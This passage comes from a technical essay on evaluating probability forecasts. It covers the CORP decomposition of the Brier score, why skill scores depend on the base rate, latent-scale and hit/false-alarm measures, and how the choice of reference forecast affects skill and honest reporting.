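The 50% forecast preceded rain and the 70% forecast preceded a dry day, so the algorithm merges them and gives both a frequency of one half. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.10, the originals scored 0.1585, and the base-rate forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24. The CORP papers call the parts miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC):

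MCB = 0.1585 − 0.10 = 0.0585

DSC = 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14

Murphy's formula without bins would have given 0.1585 and 0.24. Five forecasts are far too few for a serious estimate, but the CORP figures do depend on how well the forecasts ranked the days.

CORP's parts always add up exactly to the Brier score and are never negative. Two analysts with the same data will also get the same answer, which binning doesn't guarantee. Because CORP assumes that the event becomes more frequent as the forecast probability rises, it merges all the days into one group when a forecaster gets everything backwards. In the rainy town, the forecaster who says 28% on wet days and 72% on dry ones therefore has a DSC of zero, despite a RES of 0.048.

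Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) applied the method to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in a later paper also called *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. Four organisations forecast the same days in 2016 and 2017, for which UNC was 0.211. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Forecaster | BS | MCB | DSC | Skill | Skill if recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
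| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Trinity College Dublin had the worst Brier score and therefore the lowest skill, but its forecasts discriminated about as well as the Belgian ones and much better than the Korean ones. Its problem was calibration, which is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination. The Korean forecast is the better choice for use as it stands, but Dublin's is probably better for anyone able to recalibrate it. The recalibrated figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from correcting and grading the forecasts on the same outcomes.

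Gneiting and Resin extended CORP from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities, and defined their general R² from its parts:

R* = (DSC − MCB)/UNC

With the Brier score, this is the same skill score as before.

One of their examples compares the parts of the decomposition across forecast horizons. Since 2004 the Bank of England has published quarterly forecasts of inflation up to six quarters ahead, which imply a probability that inflation will not exceed the 2% target. The question is the same at each horizon and covers nearly the same quarters, so the base rate should hardly change. Miscalibration generally rose with the horizon and discrimination generally fell. R* was negative from four quarters ahead. Skill fell for both reasons, so recalibration alone could not have made the long-range forecasts as accurate as the short-range ones. The public data on dying cancer patients would allow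 the same analysis of doctors' forecasts at all six horizons.

### Testing whether the parts differ

Researchers could already calculate these parts, but until recently they had no general way to test whether two forecasters differed in miscalibration or discrimination. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* provides the first such tests based on large-sample theory. It recalibrates forecasts with a straight line instead of isotonic regression, so for squared error, DSC/UNC equals the squared correlation r² from the earlier identity.

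A straight line misses any curve in the relation between forecasts and outcomes, but it requires estimating only two numbers. Isotonic regression is more flexible but can fit noise. Because DSC can't fall below zero, a forecaster with no ability gets credit when the forecasts happen to rank events correctly, with no penalty when they rank them wrongly. Resin also mentions possible biases in the isotonic estimates and leaves them to future work.

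The new tests can find differences that a comparison of overall scores misses. Professional forecasters of US inflation have better average scores than the consumers in a University of Michigan survey, but the difference is usually not statistically significant. The decomposition showed that the two groups were similarly calibrated and that the professionals discriminated significantly better. Noise in the calibration part had obscured this advantage in the overall score. In the paper's simulations, the tests also detected a difference more often than an overall comparison did when only one of the parts differed.

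## Why the skill score still depends on the base rate

Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives resolution as a share of its maximum. That share depends on the base rate as well as on how well the forecaster tells cases apart. A forecaster whose ability stays the same gets a lower skill score when the event becomes rare.

### One signal at three base rates

Take a warning signal that fires in 80% of the cases where the event happens and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. Call these the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. The signal then fires in a share m of all cases:

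m = πH + (1 − π)F

The event occurs after a fraction πH/m of the warnings and in a fraction π(1 − H)/(1 − m) of the cases without a warning. A forecaster who uses these two frequencies as the forecast probabilities is perfectly calibrated, so REL is zero and the skill score is RES/UNC.

The forecast after a warning exceeds the base rate by πH/m − π = π(H − m)/m. Since H − m = (1 − π)(H − F), this equals π(1 − π)(H − F)/m. By the same steps, the forecast after a silence is below the base rate by π(1 − π)(H − F)/(1 − m). Squaring the two distances and weighting them by m and 1 − m gives

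RES = π²(1 − π)²(H − F)² × (1/m + 1/(1 − m)) = π²(1 − π)²(H − F)²/(m(1 − m))

and dividing by π(1 − π) gives the skill score:

R² = π(1 − π)(H − F)²/(m(1 − m))

| Base rate | Forecast after a warning | Forecast otherwise | Brier score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 36% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 0.075 | 17% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | 0.0097 | 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, false alarms outnumber correct warnings by about 25 to 1, so the event remains unlikely even after a warning. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) expresses R², for forecasts that make the best use of a signal, as the average forecast for events minus the average forecast for non-events. At a base rate of 10%, these averages are 25.2% and 8.3%, a difference of 17 points. At 1%, they are 3.2% and 1.0%, a difference of about 2 points.

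The false-alarm rate affects how quickly skill falls as the base rate drops. When π is far below F, R² is roughly π(H − F)²/(F(1 − F)), so halving the base rate roughly halves the skill score. A signal with the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of only 2% keeps more of its skill at low base rates. It scores 63% at a base rate of 50%, 62% at 10% and 22% at 1%.

### The same signal at one year and at five

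A trend in skill over time horizons does not by itself show a trend in discrimination, because skill also depends on the base rate. With the constant hazard of 0.1 a year used earlier, the base rate rises from 9.5% at one year to 39.3% at five. If H and F stay at 80% and 20%, the signal is equally good at both horizons, but the skill score improves from 16% to 35% while the raw Brier score worsens from 0.072 to 0.155. At twenty years, when the base rate is 86.5%, skill is back down to 21%.

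H and F may not stay fixed when the base rate changes. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, call a measure base-rate independent if it can be written as a function of H and F alone. They argue that forecasters don't control how many events occur, so a measure of skill shouldn't depend on that number as long as the events and the non-events are each still typical of their kind. But they add that H and F can change with the base rate if the population or the definition of the event changes. Lengthening the horizon changes the definition, because some cases that counted as non-events at one year count as events at five.

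Suppose the signal picks out a high-risk group once, at the start, and the group's members keep the same higher hazard throughout. To match the one-year figures, the group must contain 26% of all cases and have a hazard of 0.35 a year, against 0.026 for everyone else. After five years, 83% of the group and 12% of the others have had the event. The hit rate has fallen to 70%, the false-alarm rate has fallen to 6%, and the skill score is 45%. The forecaster knows the same thing at both horizons, namely who is in the group, but even the "base-rate independent" ingredients have changed. (The overall base rate is 30% here instead of 39%, because the high-risk cases run out early.)

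### Skill on a latent scale

Geneticists have the same problem when they compare predictions of common and rare diseases. In their usual model, each person has a latent variable called liability, the sum of many small genetic and environmental influences. Liability follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and people whose liability exceeds a threshold t get the disease. A rarer disease has a higher threshold. If a predictor explains 10% of the variance in liability, its latent R² is 10%, however common the disease is.

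Dempster and Lerner published a conversion between the two scales in 1950, and Lee, Goddard and colleagues (2012), in *A better coefficient of determination for genetic profile analysis*, adapted it to genetic risk scores. For weak signals,

observed R² ≈ latent R² × φ(t)²/(π(1 − π))

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. Raising the known part of someone's liability by a small amount x raises their probability of disease by about φ(t)x, because that is the share of people whom the change pushes over the threshold. The variance of calibrated forecasts is therefore about φ(t)² times the latent R². Dividing by π(1 − π) gives the skill score.

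| Base rate | Threshold t | Factor | Skill at a latent R² of 10%, by the formula | Exact skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.64 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.34 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.07 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The factor is 0.33 at the one-year base rate of 9.5% and 0.62 at the five-year base rate of 39.3%, so in this model too the skill score nearly doubles with no change in the predictor.

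The last column differs from the one before it because the probability of disease follows a curve as liability rises, and the formula replaces the curve with a straight line. Lee and colleagues fit a straight line to the outcomes, and for that kind of R² the formula holds at any strength. For calibrated probabilities the exact version is

R² = (P₂ − π²)/(π(1 − π))

P₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables whose correlation is the latent R² both exceed t. It appears in the formula because the average squared forecast is the chance that two people whom the forecaster can't tell apart both get the disease.

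Cattle breeders routinely use the conversion, as in *Genetic Evaluation of Beef Sires Using a Beef‐on‐Dairy Crossbred Reference Population*. *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects* provides a check on real data by reporting heritabilities, the R² values that a perfect genetic predictor would have. For depigmentation in Nellore cattle, the latent heritability was 0.54. The formula converts this to 0.12 on the observed scale, where the direct estimate was 0.11. For loin defects, the latent value of 0.37 converts to 0.07, and the direct estimate was 0.06.

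### When the conversion can be reversed

Dividing an observed R² by the factor gives a latent R² that doesn't depend on the base rate, but only if several assumptions hold. The latent variable must be normally distributed. The base rate must change because the threshold moves, with no change in how the predictor relates to the latent variable. The forecasts must be calibrated, or recalibrated first, because the formula has no term for miscalibration. For probability forecasts, the signal must also be weak unless one uses the exact version.

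Lee and colleagues tested the conversion on 10,000 simulated people at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. It recovered the true values when the latent variable was normally distributed, but not when it followed a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails.

The sample also has to reflect the population. Medical studies often recruit as many patients as healthy people, even for a rare disease, which greatly inflates the observed R². For a predictor with a latent R² of 10% and a disease that affects 1% of people, Lee and colleagues' correction formula gives an observed R² of about 0.7% in a random sample and 16% in a sample where half the people are ill.

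The model suits some questions about time horizons well. In forecasts of whether a patient will die within a given time, the latent variable can be survival time, suitably transformed, with early deaths at the top of the scale. A longer horizon then lowers the threshold. If a doctor's information explains the same share of the variation in survival times across the whole scale, the latent R² is the same at every horizon.

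We can use this to re-examine the doctors' forecasts for dying cancer patients. The table below converts their skill scores in two ways. The first finds the warning signal, with equal error rates for deaths and survivals, that would have earned the same skill score. The second finds the latent R² with the exact formula.

| Time horizon | Share who died | Doctors' skill | Equivalent signal (H and F) | Latent R² |
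|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5% | 0.34 | 96% and 4% | 0.73 |
| 7 days | 13.7% | 0.41 | 89% and 11% | 0.68 |
| 60 days | 56.8% | 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 0.39 |

The skill score rises between one day and seven, but both converted measures fall. Between one day and sixty, the skill score falls by only about a quarter, while the latent R² falls by almost half. The one-day and sixty-day intervals overlap as skill scores but not as latent R². The lower end of the one-day interval, a skill score of 0.18, corresponds to a latent R² of 0.53, and the upper end of the sixty-day interval, 0.30, corresponds to 0.46. This is fairly good evidence that doctors discriminate less well at sixty days than at one, which the skill scores alone could not establish.

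These conversions assume perfect calibration. If the doctors were miscalibrated at some horizon, they discriminated better there than the table suggests. The simple formula is useless here because it gives a latent R² above 2 at one day.

### Measures built from hits and false alarms

The simplest base-rate independent measure is H − F, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1884. Meteorologists call it the Peirce score, and medical researchers call it the Youden index. For the 80/20 signal it is 0.6 at every base rate. Another base-rate independent measure is the odds ratio, H(1 − F)/(F(1 − H)), which is 16 for the same signal.

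Peirce was responding to the tornado forecasts of John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. Ebert and Milne (2022) retell the story in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. In the spring of 1884 Finley made 2,803 yes-or-no predictions and got over 96% right. Critics soon pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98% of the time. But Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised false alarms in only 72 of the 2,752 cases without one, so his Peirce score was 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52.

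The Peirce score ignores calibration. If Finley's predictions are read as forecasts of 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 0.034 and the base-rate forecast's is 0.018, which gives a skill score of −0.90. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had forecast those probabilities instead, his skill score would have been 0.14. The Peirce score is 0.52 in both cases.

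It also requires a yes-or-no forecast, and a forecaster can change H and F by warning more or less readily. Ferro and Stephenson made up an example with 1,000 forecasts in each of two periods. The table adds the R² that the warnings would have if they were converted to calibrated probabilities.

| | Base rate | H | F | Peirce score | Odds ratio | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 10% | 55% | 5% | 0.50 | 23 | 25% |
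| Second period, system unchanged | 30% | 55% | 5% | 0.50 | 23 | 33% |
| Second period, more warnings | 30% | 65% | 15% | 0.50 | 11 | 25% |

Ferro and Stephenson write that any change in a base-rate independent measure must reflect a change in skill. But in the last row, the system is as good as before by the Peirce score and much worse by the odds ratio, so choosing a base-rate independent measure does not settle which aspect of skill to hold constant. R² happens to be the same in the first and last rows, although both the base rate and the system changed.

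For probability forecasts, the usual choice is the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots H against F as one lowers the probability threshold for a warning, and the area under it equals the concordance statistic described earlier. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses this area alongside the Brier skill score and notes that it has no explicit dependence on the base rate. For the 80/20 signal, the area is 0.80 at every base rate.

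The ROC area depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. Kattan and Gerds used simulated patients to show what this misses. They fitted models to data in which 40%, 25% or 10% of patients had the event, then tested all of them on patients with an event rate of 40%. The models from the lower-risk data gave probabilities that were too low, which reduced their skill scores and made them negative when the predictor carried no information. The ROC area was nearly the same for all the models because they ranked patients by the same single variable.

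Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) confirm in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* that changing the mix of patients and healthy people in a sample doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, apart from chance. But if two diseases have the same latent R², the rarer one has the larger area. By their formula, a latent R² of 10% gives an area of 0.64 at a base rate of 50%, 0.67 at 10% and 0.73 at 1%. Over the same base rates, the skill score falls from 6.4% to 0.9%. Among real diseases, the share of the genetic variance that a test must capture to reach an area of 0.75 ranges from 10% for Crohn's disease to 74% for bladder cancer, although differences in heritability explain part of that range.

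One could instead keep the squared errors and average them separately for events and non-events. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* shows that these two averages don't change with the mix of events and non-events, whereas Murphy's terms generally do. But according to the paper, scores that reweight the averages, for example by weighting them equally whatever the base rate, are generally not proper. Under equal weights, a forecaster who knows only that the base rate is 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 50%, because events and non-events count as if they were equally common.

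### Is the dependence a fault?

One can argue that the skill score should fall. A signal that raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 4% leaves almost all of the uncertainty about where disasters strike, and an R² of 2% reflects that. The 80% hit rate sounds better only because it doesn't count false alarms.

*One Curve, Different Weights* supports this view with an argument about decisions. If many people each act when the risk exceeds a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the skill score of a calibrated forecast that makes full use of its signal is the average Peirce score of their decisions. At a base rate of 1%, the 80/20 signal changes the decisions only of people with thresholds between 0.25% and 3.9%. Their decisions have a Peirce score of 0.6 and everyone else's have 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.036, or about 2%.

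The assumption that thresholds are spread evenly is weak. People may well evacuate for a 2% chance of a tornado rather than wait for 90%. If everyone's threshold lay between 0.25% and 3.9%, the same average would be 0.6. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers a "bounded" Brier skill score, which clips the probabilities to a limited range, and interprets this score as the fraction by which using the classifier reduces expected regret, compared with not using it.

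Critics of this dependence want to measure the forecaster's information regardless of how common the event is. Ferro and Stephenson are mainly concerned with monitoring forecasts over time. If a measure depends on the base rate, it could change because the forecasters got better or worse or because the events became more or less common, and the measure alone can't show which. Statisticians have objected to R² for yes-or-no outcomes on related grounds. Cox and Wermuth (1992), in *A Comment on the Coefficient of Determination for Binary Responses*, point out that R² can take only a limited range of values when the probabilities are not too extreme. For instance, if all the true probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, R² can't exceed 36%.

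In 1885 M. H. Doolittle proposed scoring Finley's forecasts by multiplying the Peirce score by the difference between how often tornadoes followed warnings and how often they followed other forecasts. For Finley this is 0.52 × 0.27 = 0.14. Doolittle's product is algebraically the same as the R² formula for a warning signal, so objections to it apply to R² too. Ebert and Milne object on more philosophical grounds that forecasters try to fit their predictions to the world, but Doolittle's second factor measures how well the world fits the predictions.

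This is a good objection to scoring yes-or-no warnings that way, but it is less convincing for probabilities. Someone told that the chance of a tornado is 28% needs to know how often tornadoes follow such a forecast, and the second factor uses that frequency.

They also argue that missing a rare disaster is worse than raising a false alarm. They compare a forecaster who has 5 hits, 1 miss and 5 false alarms with one who has 5 hits, 5 misses and 1 false alarm, each with 500 correct predictions of no event. The Peirce scores are 0.82 and 0.50, while R² is 0.41 for both. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that this feature of the Peirce score would become a drawback for severe events that are common.

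Psychologists face the same choice when they measure how strongly a test score relates to a yes-or-no outcome. In *When effect sizes disagree*, McGrath and Meyer compare the correlation coefficient, which is sensitive to the base rate, with the standardised difference between the two groups' means. They find that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. For the calibrated forecasts from the 80/20 signal, the correlation with the outcome is 0.60 at a base rate of 50% and 0.15 at 1%.

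Kattan and Gerds, who promote the skill score for medical use, warn against comparing it across populations. A test that behaves like the 80/20 signal would score 36% in a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease and 2% in a screening programme where 1% do. Both numbers correctly describe how much the test improves predictions in that setting, but comparing them does not show whether the test works better in the clinic. The same caution applies to comparing time horizons with different base rates. To find out whether forecasters know less about the distant future, one needs H and F, the ROC area or a latent R² at each horizon, plus a calibration check.

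### Wheatcroft's criticisms

Wheatcroft objects to skill scores even when the base rate doesn't change. The first of his three criticisms, described earlier, is that a perfect score is usually unattainable. He has weather forecasting in mind. The atmosphere is chaotic and instruments measure its current state imperfectly, so even a perfect model could at best produce the right probabilities.

But a perfect raw Brier score of 0 is just as unattainable, so the criticism doesn't favour raw scores. Because of this limit, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can score close to the base-rate forecast. In one of Hoessly's simulations, where the true probabilities clustered around 50%, such a forecaster typically got a skill score of only about 9%.

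The best achievable score is usually unknown, but genetics is a partial exception. Studies of relatives can be used to estimate heritability, which limits how well any genetic test can predict. Wray and colleagues estimate that even a perfect genetic predictor of bladder cancer would have an ROC area of only 0.79.

His second criticism is that dividing by a noisy reference score biases the skill score in small samples. He found this bias in simulated probability forecasts as well as in the earlier example of a continuous quantity, and adds that significance tests based on the skill score would too often lead to the conclusion that the reference forecaster is superior. The bias shrinks as the number of forecasts grows and disappears if the reference score is known in advance.

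The third criticism is that dividing by a reference destroys the score's meaning. This is most persuasive for the logarithmic score, which Wheatcroft calls ignorance. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is a number of bits, and an advantage of one bit means having given the outcomes twice the probability, on geometric average. Dividing by a reference turns that difference into a percentage of the possible bits, which can't be interpreted this way.

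Less meaning is lost when the Brier score is converted to a skill score, since Wheatcroft himself says the Brier score's meaning is much less clear to begin with. The conversion arguably adds meaning. For calibrated forecasts, R² is the difference between the average forecast for events and for non-events, and also the average quality of decisions across evenly spread thresholds. For miscalibrated forecasts, one has to subtract REL/UNC, and the interpretation is less neat.

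As an alternative, Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores and calls it relative skill. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* uses the difference for the logarithmic score but keeps the ratio for the Brier score. But differences depend on the base rate even more than R² does. The table shows how much the 80/20 signal improves on the base-rate forecast.

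| Base rate | R² | Difference in Brier score | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36% | 0.0900 | 0.278 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.0152 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

Between the first row and the last, R² falls by a factor of about 17, the difference in bits by a factor of about 23, and the difference in Brier score by a factor of more than 400. Relative skill works well for testing whether one forecaster beats another on the same questions, but it would be more misleading than the skill score for comparisons across time horizons with different base rates.

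## Choosing and estimating the reference forecast

A skill score can change a great deal with the choice of reference. Suppose events happen 10% of the time and a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.08. Compared with always forecasting 10%, which scores 0.09, the forecaster has a skill score of 11%. Compared with always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, the same forecasts have a skill score of 68%.

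| Reference | Its forecast | What a positive skill score means |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% for every question | Better than refusing to take a view |
| Base rate of the scored questions | How often these events turned out to happen | Better than the best constant forecast, chosen in hindsight |
| Base rate from earlier data | How often similar events happened before | Better than a constant forecast someone could have made at the time |
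| Base rate for the same horizon | How often the event happens within that length of time | Better than knowing only how the probability changes with time |
| Persistence | The present state continues | Better than assuming that nothing will change |
| Market or crowd price | The probability implied by the price at the time | Better than what traders or other forecasters already knew |

A base rate can come from the scored questions or from earlier data, as long as it has the same time horizon as the forecasts.

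Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), explain why there is no single benchmark for "no skill". Some meteorologists wanted an equitable score, one that gives every constant forecast the same expected score, since all of them are equally unskilled. But if an event has a 10% chance, a strictly proper score must give a forecast of 10% a better expected score than a forecast of 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson would give up equitability and ask forecasters to beat the best unskilled forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant forecast of the base rate.

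Even "random guessing" has two meanings. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests AI models on questions from the betting market Kalshi, uses the term for always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses it for drawing a probability at random between 0 and 1, which scores 0.33 on average. If 10% of the events happen, always forecasting 10% gives a skill score of 64% against the first reference and 73% against the second.

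### How a poor reference creates skill

As shown earlier, a constant forecast of q has an expected score of

BS_ref = π(1 − π) + (q − π)²

Someone who knows only the base rate avoids the second term, so their skill score against q is

(q − π)²/(π(1 − π) + (q − π)²)

The skill score of a base-rate forecast against a constant reference forecast q is zero if q equals the base rate π and positive for any other q. At a base rate of 10% and a reference of 50%, it is 0.16/0.25 = 64%. A forecaster who does worse than the base-rate forecast can also get a positive skill score. In the same example, a Brier score of 0.108 is a fifth worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.09, but its skill score against the 50% reference is 57%.

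The choice of reference matters much less when the base rate is near 50%. At a base rate of 42%, the base-rate forecast scores 0.244, so a forecaster who scores 0.20 has a skill score of 18% against the base rate and 20% against a constant 50%.

A reference for the wrong time horizon is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst uses the one-year base rate of 9.5% as the reference at every horizon for the events with a constant hazard of 0.1 a year. The forecaster in the table knows only the correct base rate for each horizon.

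| Time horizon | Base rate | Forecaster's score | Score of the 9.5% reference | Apparent skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0 |
| 2 years | 18.1% | 0.148 | 0.156 | 5% |
| 5 years | 39.3% | 0.239 | 0.328 | 27% |
| 10 years | 63.2% | 0.233 | 0.521 | 55% |

The forecaster seems to get better at longer horizons, but pooling the horizons can create the opposite trend. If half of the questions run for one year and half for five, their joint base rate is 24.4%. The same forecaster's skill score against that reference is 21% at one year and 9% at five.

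Ecologists and meteorologists avoid both errors by letting the reference change with the horizon. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) describes a reference that gives the long-term mean for each lead time. The "forecast skill horizon" is the lead time at which a forecast is no longer more accurate than this reference. With the fixed 9.5% reference above, an uninformed forecaster would never reach the forecast skill horizon. In survival studies, the Kaplan–Meier estimate for each date gives the base rate for that horizon.

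### Persistence

A persistence forecast assumes that the present state will continue. If it is raining today, the forecast for tomorrow is 100%, and otherwise it is 0%. How well this works depends on r, the correlation between the present state and the state at the time horizon. A persistence forecast is wrong whenever the state changes, so if the base rate is stable its expected score is

2π(1 − π)(1 − r)

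The persistence forecast is better than the base-rate forecast only if r is above 0.5. A mixture of the two is better still. It starts from the base rate and moves a fraction r of the way towards the present state, which gives an expected score of π(1 − π)(1 − r²).

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argued that this mixture should often be the reference. Forecasters generally agreed that skill scores should use the most accurate naive method as the reference. Meteorologists had known for about thirty years that the mixture was more accurate than either climatology or persistence alone, but few used it. Murphy expected many operational weather forecasts to show less skill when measured against it.

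For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days and rain on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.4, the mixture forecasts a 58% chance of rain after a wet day and 18% after a dry one. The last column of the table gives the skill of a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.150.

| Reference | Score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.252 | 40% |
| Base rate | 0.210 | 29% |
| Mixture | 0.176 | 15% |

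Persistence gets worse as the horizon lengthens, so it is a risky reference for comparing horizons. If the correlation in this town falls to 0.16 at two days and 0.064 at three, the persistence forecast scores 0.353 and then 0.393. Someone who always forecasts 30% would have a skill score against it of 17% at one day and 47% at three. The mixture avoids this problem because it moves towards the base rate as the correlation fades.

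When a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, it hasn't happened yet, so a persistence forecast is always 0%. Against this reference, someone who knows only the base rate and always forecasts it has a skill score equal to the base rate. With a hazard of 0.1 a year, this score is 9.5% at one year and 39.3% at five.

### Estimating the base rate

Analysts usually take the base rate from the questions they are scoring. This is convenient, but nobody knew that frequency when the forecasts were made. It is also the best constant forecast for those questions, so even a forecaster who gives the true long-run base rate every time can at most tie with it.

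The size of this advantage is easy to work out. Let ō be the share of n independent events that happened. A constant forecast of the true rate π scores ō(1 − ō) + (π − ō)². On average the whole expression equals π(1 − π), and the second term equals π(1 − π)/n. The average score of the sample base rate is therefore

π(1 − π)(1 − 1/n)

Based on the ratio of the two averages, a forecast of the true base rate has a skill score of 1 − n/(n − 1), or −1/(n − 1). This is about −5% for 20 questions and −1% for 100.

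Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, correct the uncertainty term by multiplying it by n/(n − 1). Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested this on 100 simulated data sets of 250 forecasts each, where the true uncertainty was 0.21. On average, the usual estimate was 0.0006 too low and the corrected one was 0.0002 too high. But both estimates typically varied by about 0.012 between data sets, so the bias hardly mattered at that sample size. In very small samples, the correction can push the estimate above the maximum possible uncertainty of 0.25. For example, if the event occurs in five of ten cases, the corrected estimate is 0.278.

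Another approach is to leave each question out of its own reference. Suppose 6 of 20 events happen. For an event that happened, the reference is the frequency among the other 19, or 5/19 = 26%. For one that didn't, it is 6/19 = 32%. The reference is always a little lower for the events that happened, so it scores worse than the constant sample base rate (0.233 versus 0.210 here). On average, leaving one out overcorrects, and a forecast of the true base rate gets a skill score of about +1/n instead of −1/(n − 1).

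A base rate estimated from earlier data avoids hindsight. If it comes from m independent past cases, its error adds π(1 − π)/m to the expected reference score, where π is the true rate. A forecaster who always predicts π therefore gets an R² of about 1/(m + 1). The table compares the methods with 20 cases each.

| Source of the base rate | Average reference score | Skill of the true base rate |
|---|---|---|
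| The 20 scored questions | 0.95 × π(1 − π) | −5.3% |
| The other 19, for each question | 1.053 × π(1 − π) | +5.0% |
| 20 earlier cases | 1.05 × π(1 − π) | +4.8% |

More past cases make the estimate more precise, but only if they resemble the new ones. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, used the previous 30 years of observations for each place and day of the year. Adding the two days on either side of each date increased the number of observations from 30 to 150 and gave a better reference. Rain on neighbouring days is correlated, so the gain is smaller than a fivefold increase suggests. The satellite record covered only 1998 to 2014, so for satellite data the researchers used every year in that period except the one they were scoring.

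Older data can also be out of date. Leka, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II. Benchmarks, Metrics and Performance Results*, compared operational forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. Solar activity rises and falls over about eleven years, so a long-run average could have been far from the rate in those two years. The paper used the event rate of the test period as the reference, and its competing forecasts included a "no-skill" forecast based on 120 days of flare records. Unlike a single base rate, a recent rate like this can follow changes in activity within the test period.

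Jolliffe and Stephenson describe a related problem with ensemble forecasts, in which a weather model runs m times and the forecast probability is the share of runs with rain. Even if each run were a random draw from the past climate, the shares would vary by chance and score π(1 − π)(1 + 1/m) on average. Such a ten-run ensemble would therefore score 10% worse than the base rate on average. In 2005, Müller and colleagues proposed adding the same penalty to the reference score. This is a sensible way to judge the weather model, but if the ordinary skill score is negative, users of the ten-run forecast would still be better off with the base rate.

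### References and honest forecasting

The earlier example of two events showed that a skill score based on the sample base rate is not quite proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson say that it becomes proper only in the limit of a large sample, and that Simon Mason was mistaken when he claimed in 2004 that it was proper. Murphy had already shown the problem in 1973, in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*. He found that the incentive to misreport was generally modest and that the score was approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

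Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent events has a 10% chance. To maximise the expected skill score against the sample base rate, the forecaster should say about 13% for each. (This excludes outcomes in which all or none of the events happen, because the skill score is then undefined.) With 100 such events, the best forecast is about 9%.

Leaving each question out of its own reference doesn't remove this incentive. It always multiplies the sample base rate's score by (n/(n − 1))², so the same forecasts maximise the expected skill score.

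Earlier data can remove the incentive, depending on how the analyst uses them. Jolliffe and Stephenson divide by π(1 − π), with π taken from other data, so the divisor is constant and the score stays proper. MacKay warns that the score becomes improper if the analyst instead scores a reference other than the uniform forecast on the actual events. For example, a constant reference forecast of 10% for ten events scores 0.01 if none happen and 0.09 if one does, so the same error lowers the skill score nine times as much in the first case. A forecaster who believes each event has a 10% chance then does best by forecasting only about 2%. With 100 events, the best forecast is about 9%. The uniform forecast of 50% avoids this problem because it scores 0.25 whatever happens.

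A fixed divisor is therefore the safest choice for a small tournament with a prize. It is less suited to describing past performance, because it is not the score of any forecast on the questions being scored. If the event was unusually common in the sample, forecasters would seem less skilled for that reason alone.

The incentive is much stronger if analysts calculate a skill score for each forecast separately and then average the scores. Murphy found that a skill score for individual forecasts could encourage considerable hedging. Against a reference of 10%, for example, an error of the same size counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Someone who believes an event has a 50% chance would therefore maximize their expected score by forecasting 1.2%.

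### Rare events

Any estimate of the reference score is imprecise when events are rare. Leka and colleagues' test period had 731 days, which is enough for the weaker flares but not for the strongest. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that the days are independent.

| Flares of at least class | Days with a flare | Base rate | 95% interval | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
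| C | 188 | 25.7% | 22.7% to 29.0% | 0.175 to 0.206 |
| M | 26 | 3.6% | 2.4% to 5.2% | 0.024 to 0.049 |
| X | 3 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.2% | 0.001 to 0.012 |

For X-class flares, the upper end of the reference score's range is more than eight times the lower end. Leka and colleagues concluded that three event days were too few for a meaningful evaluation.

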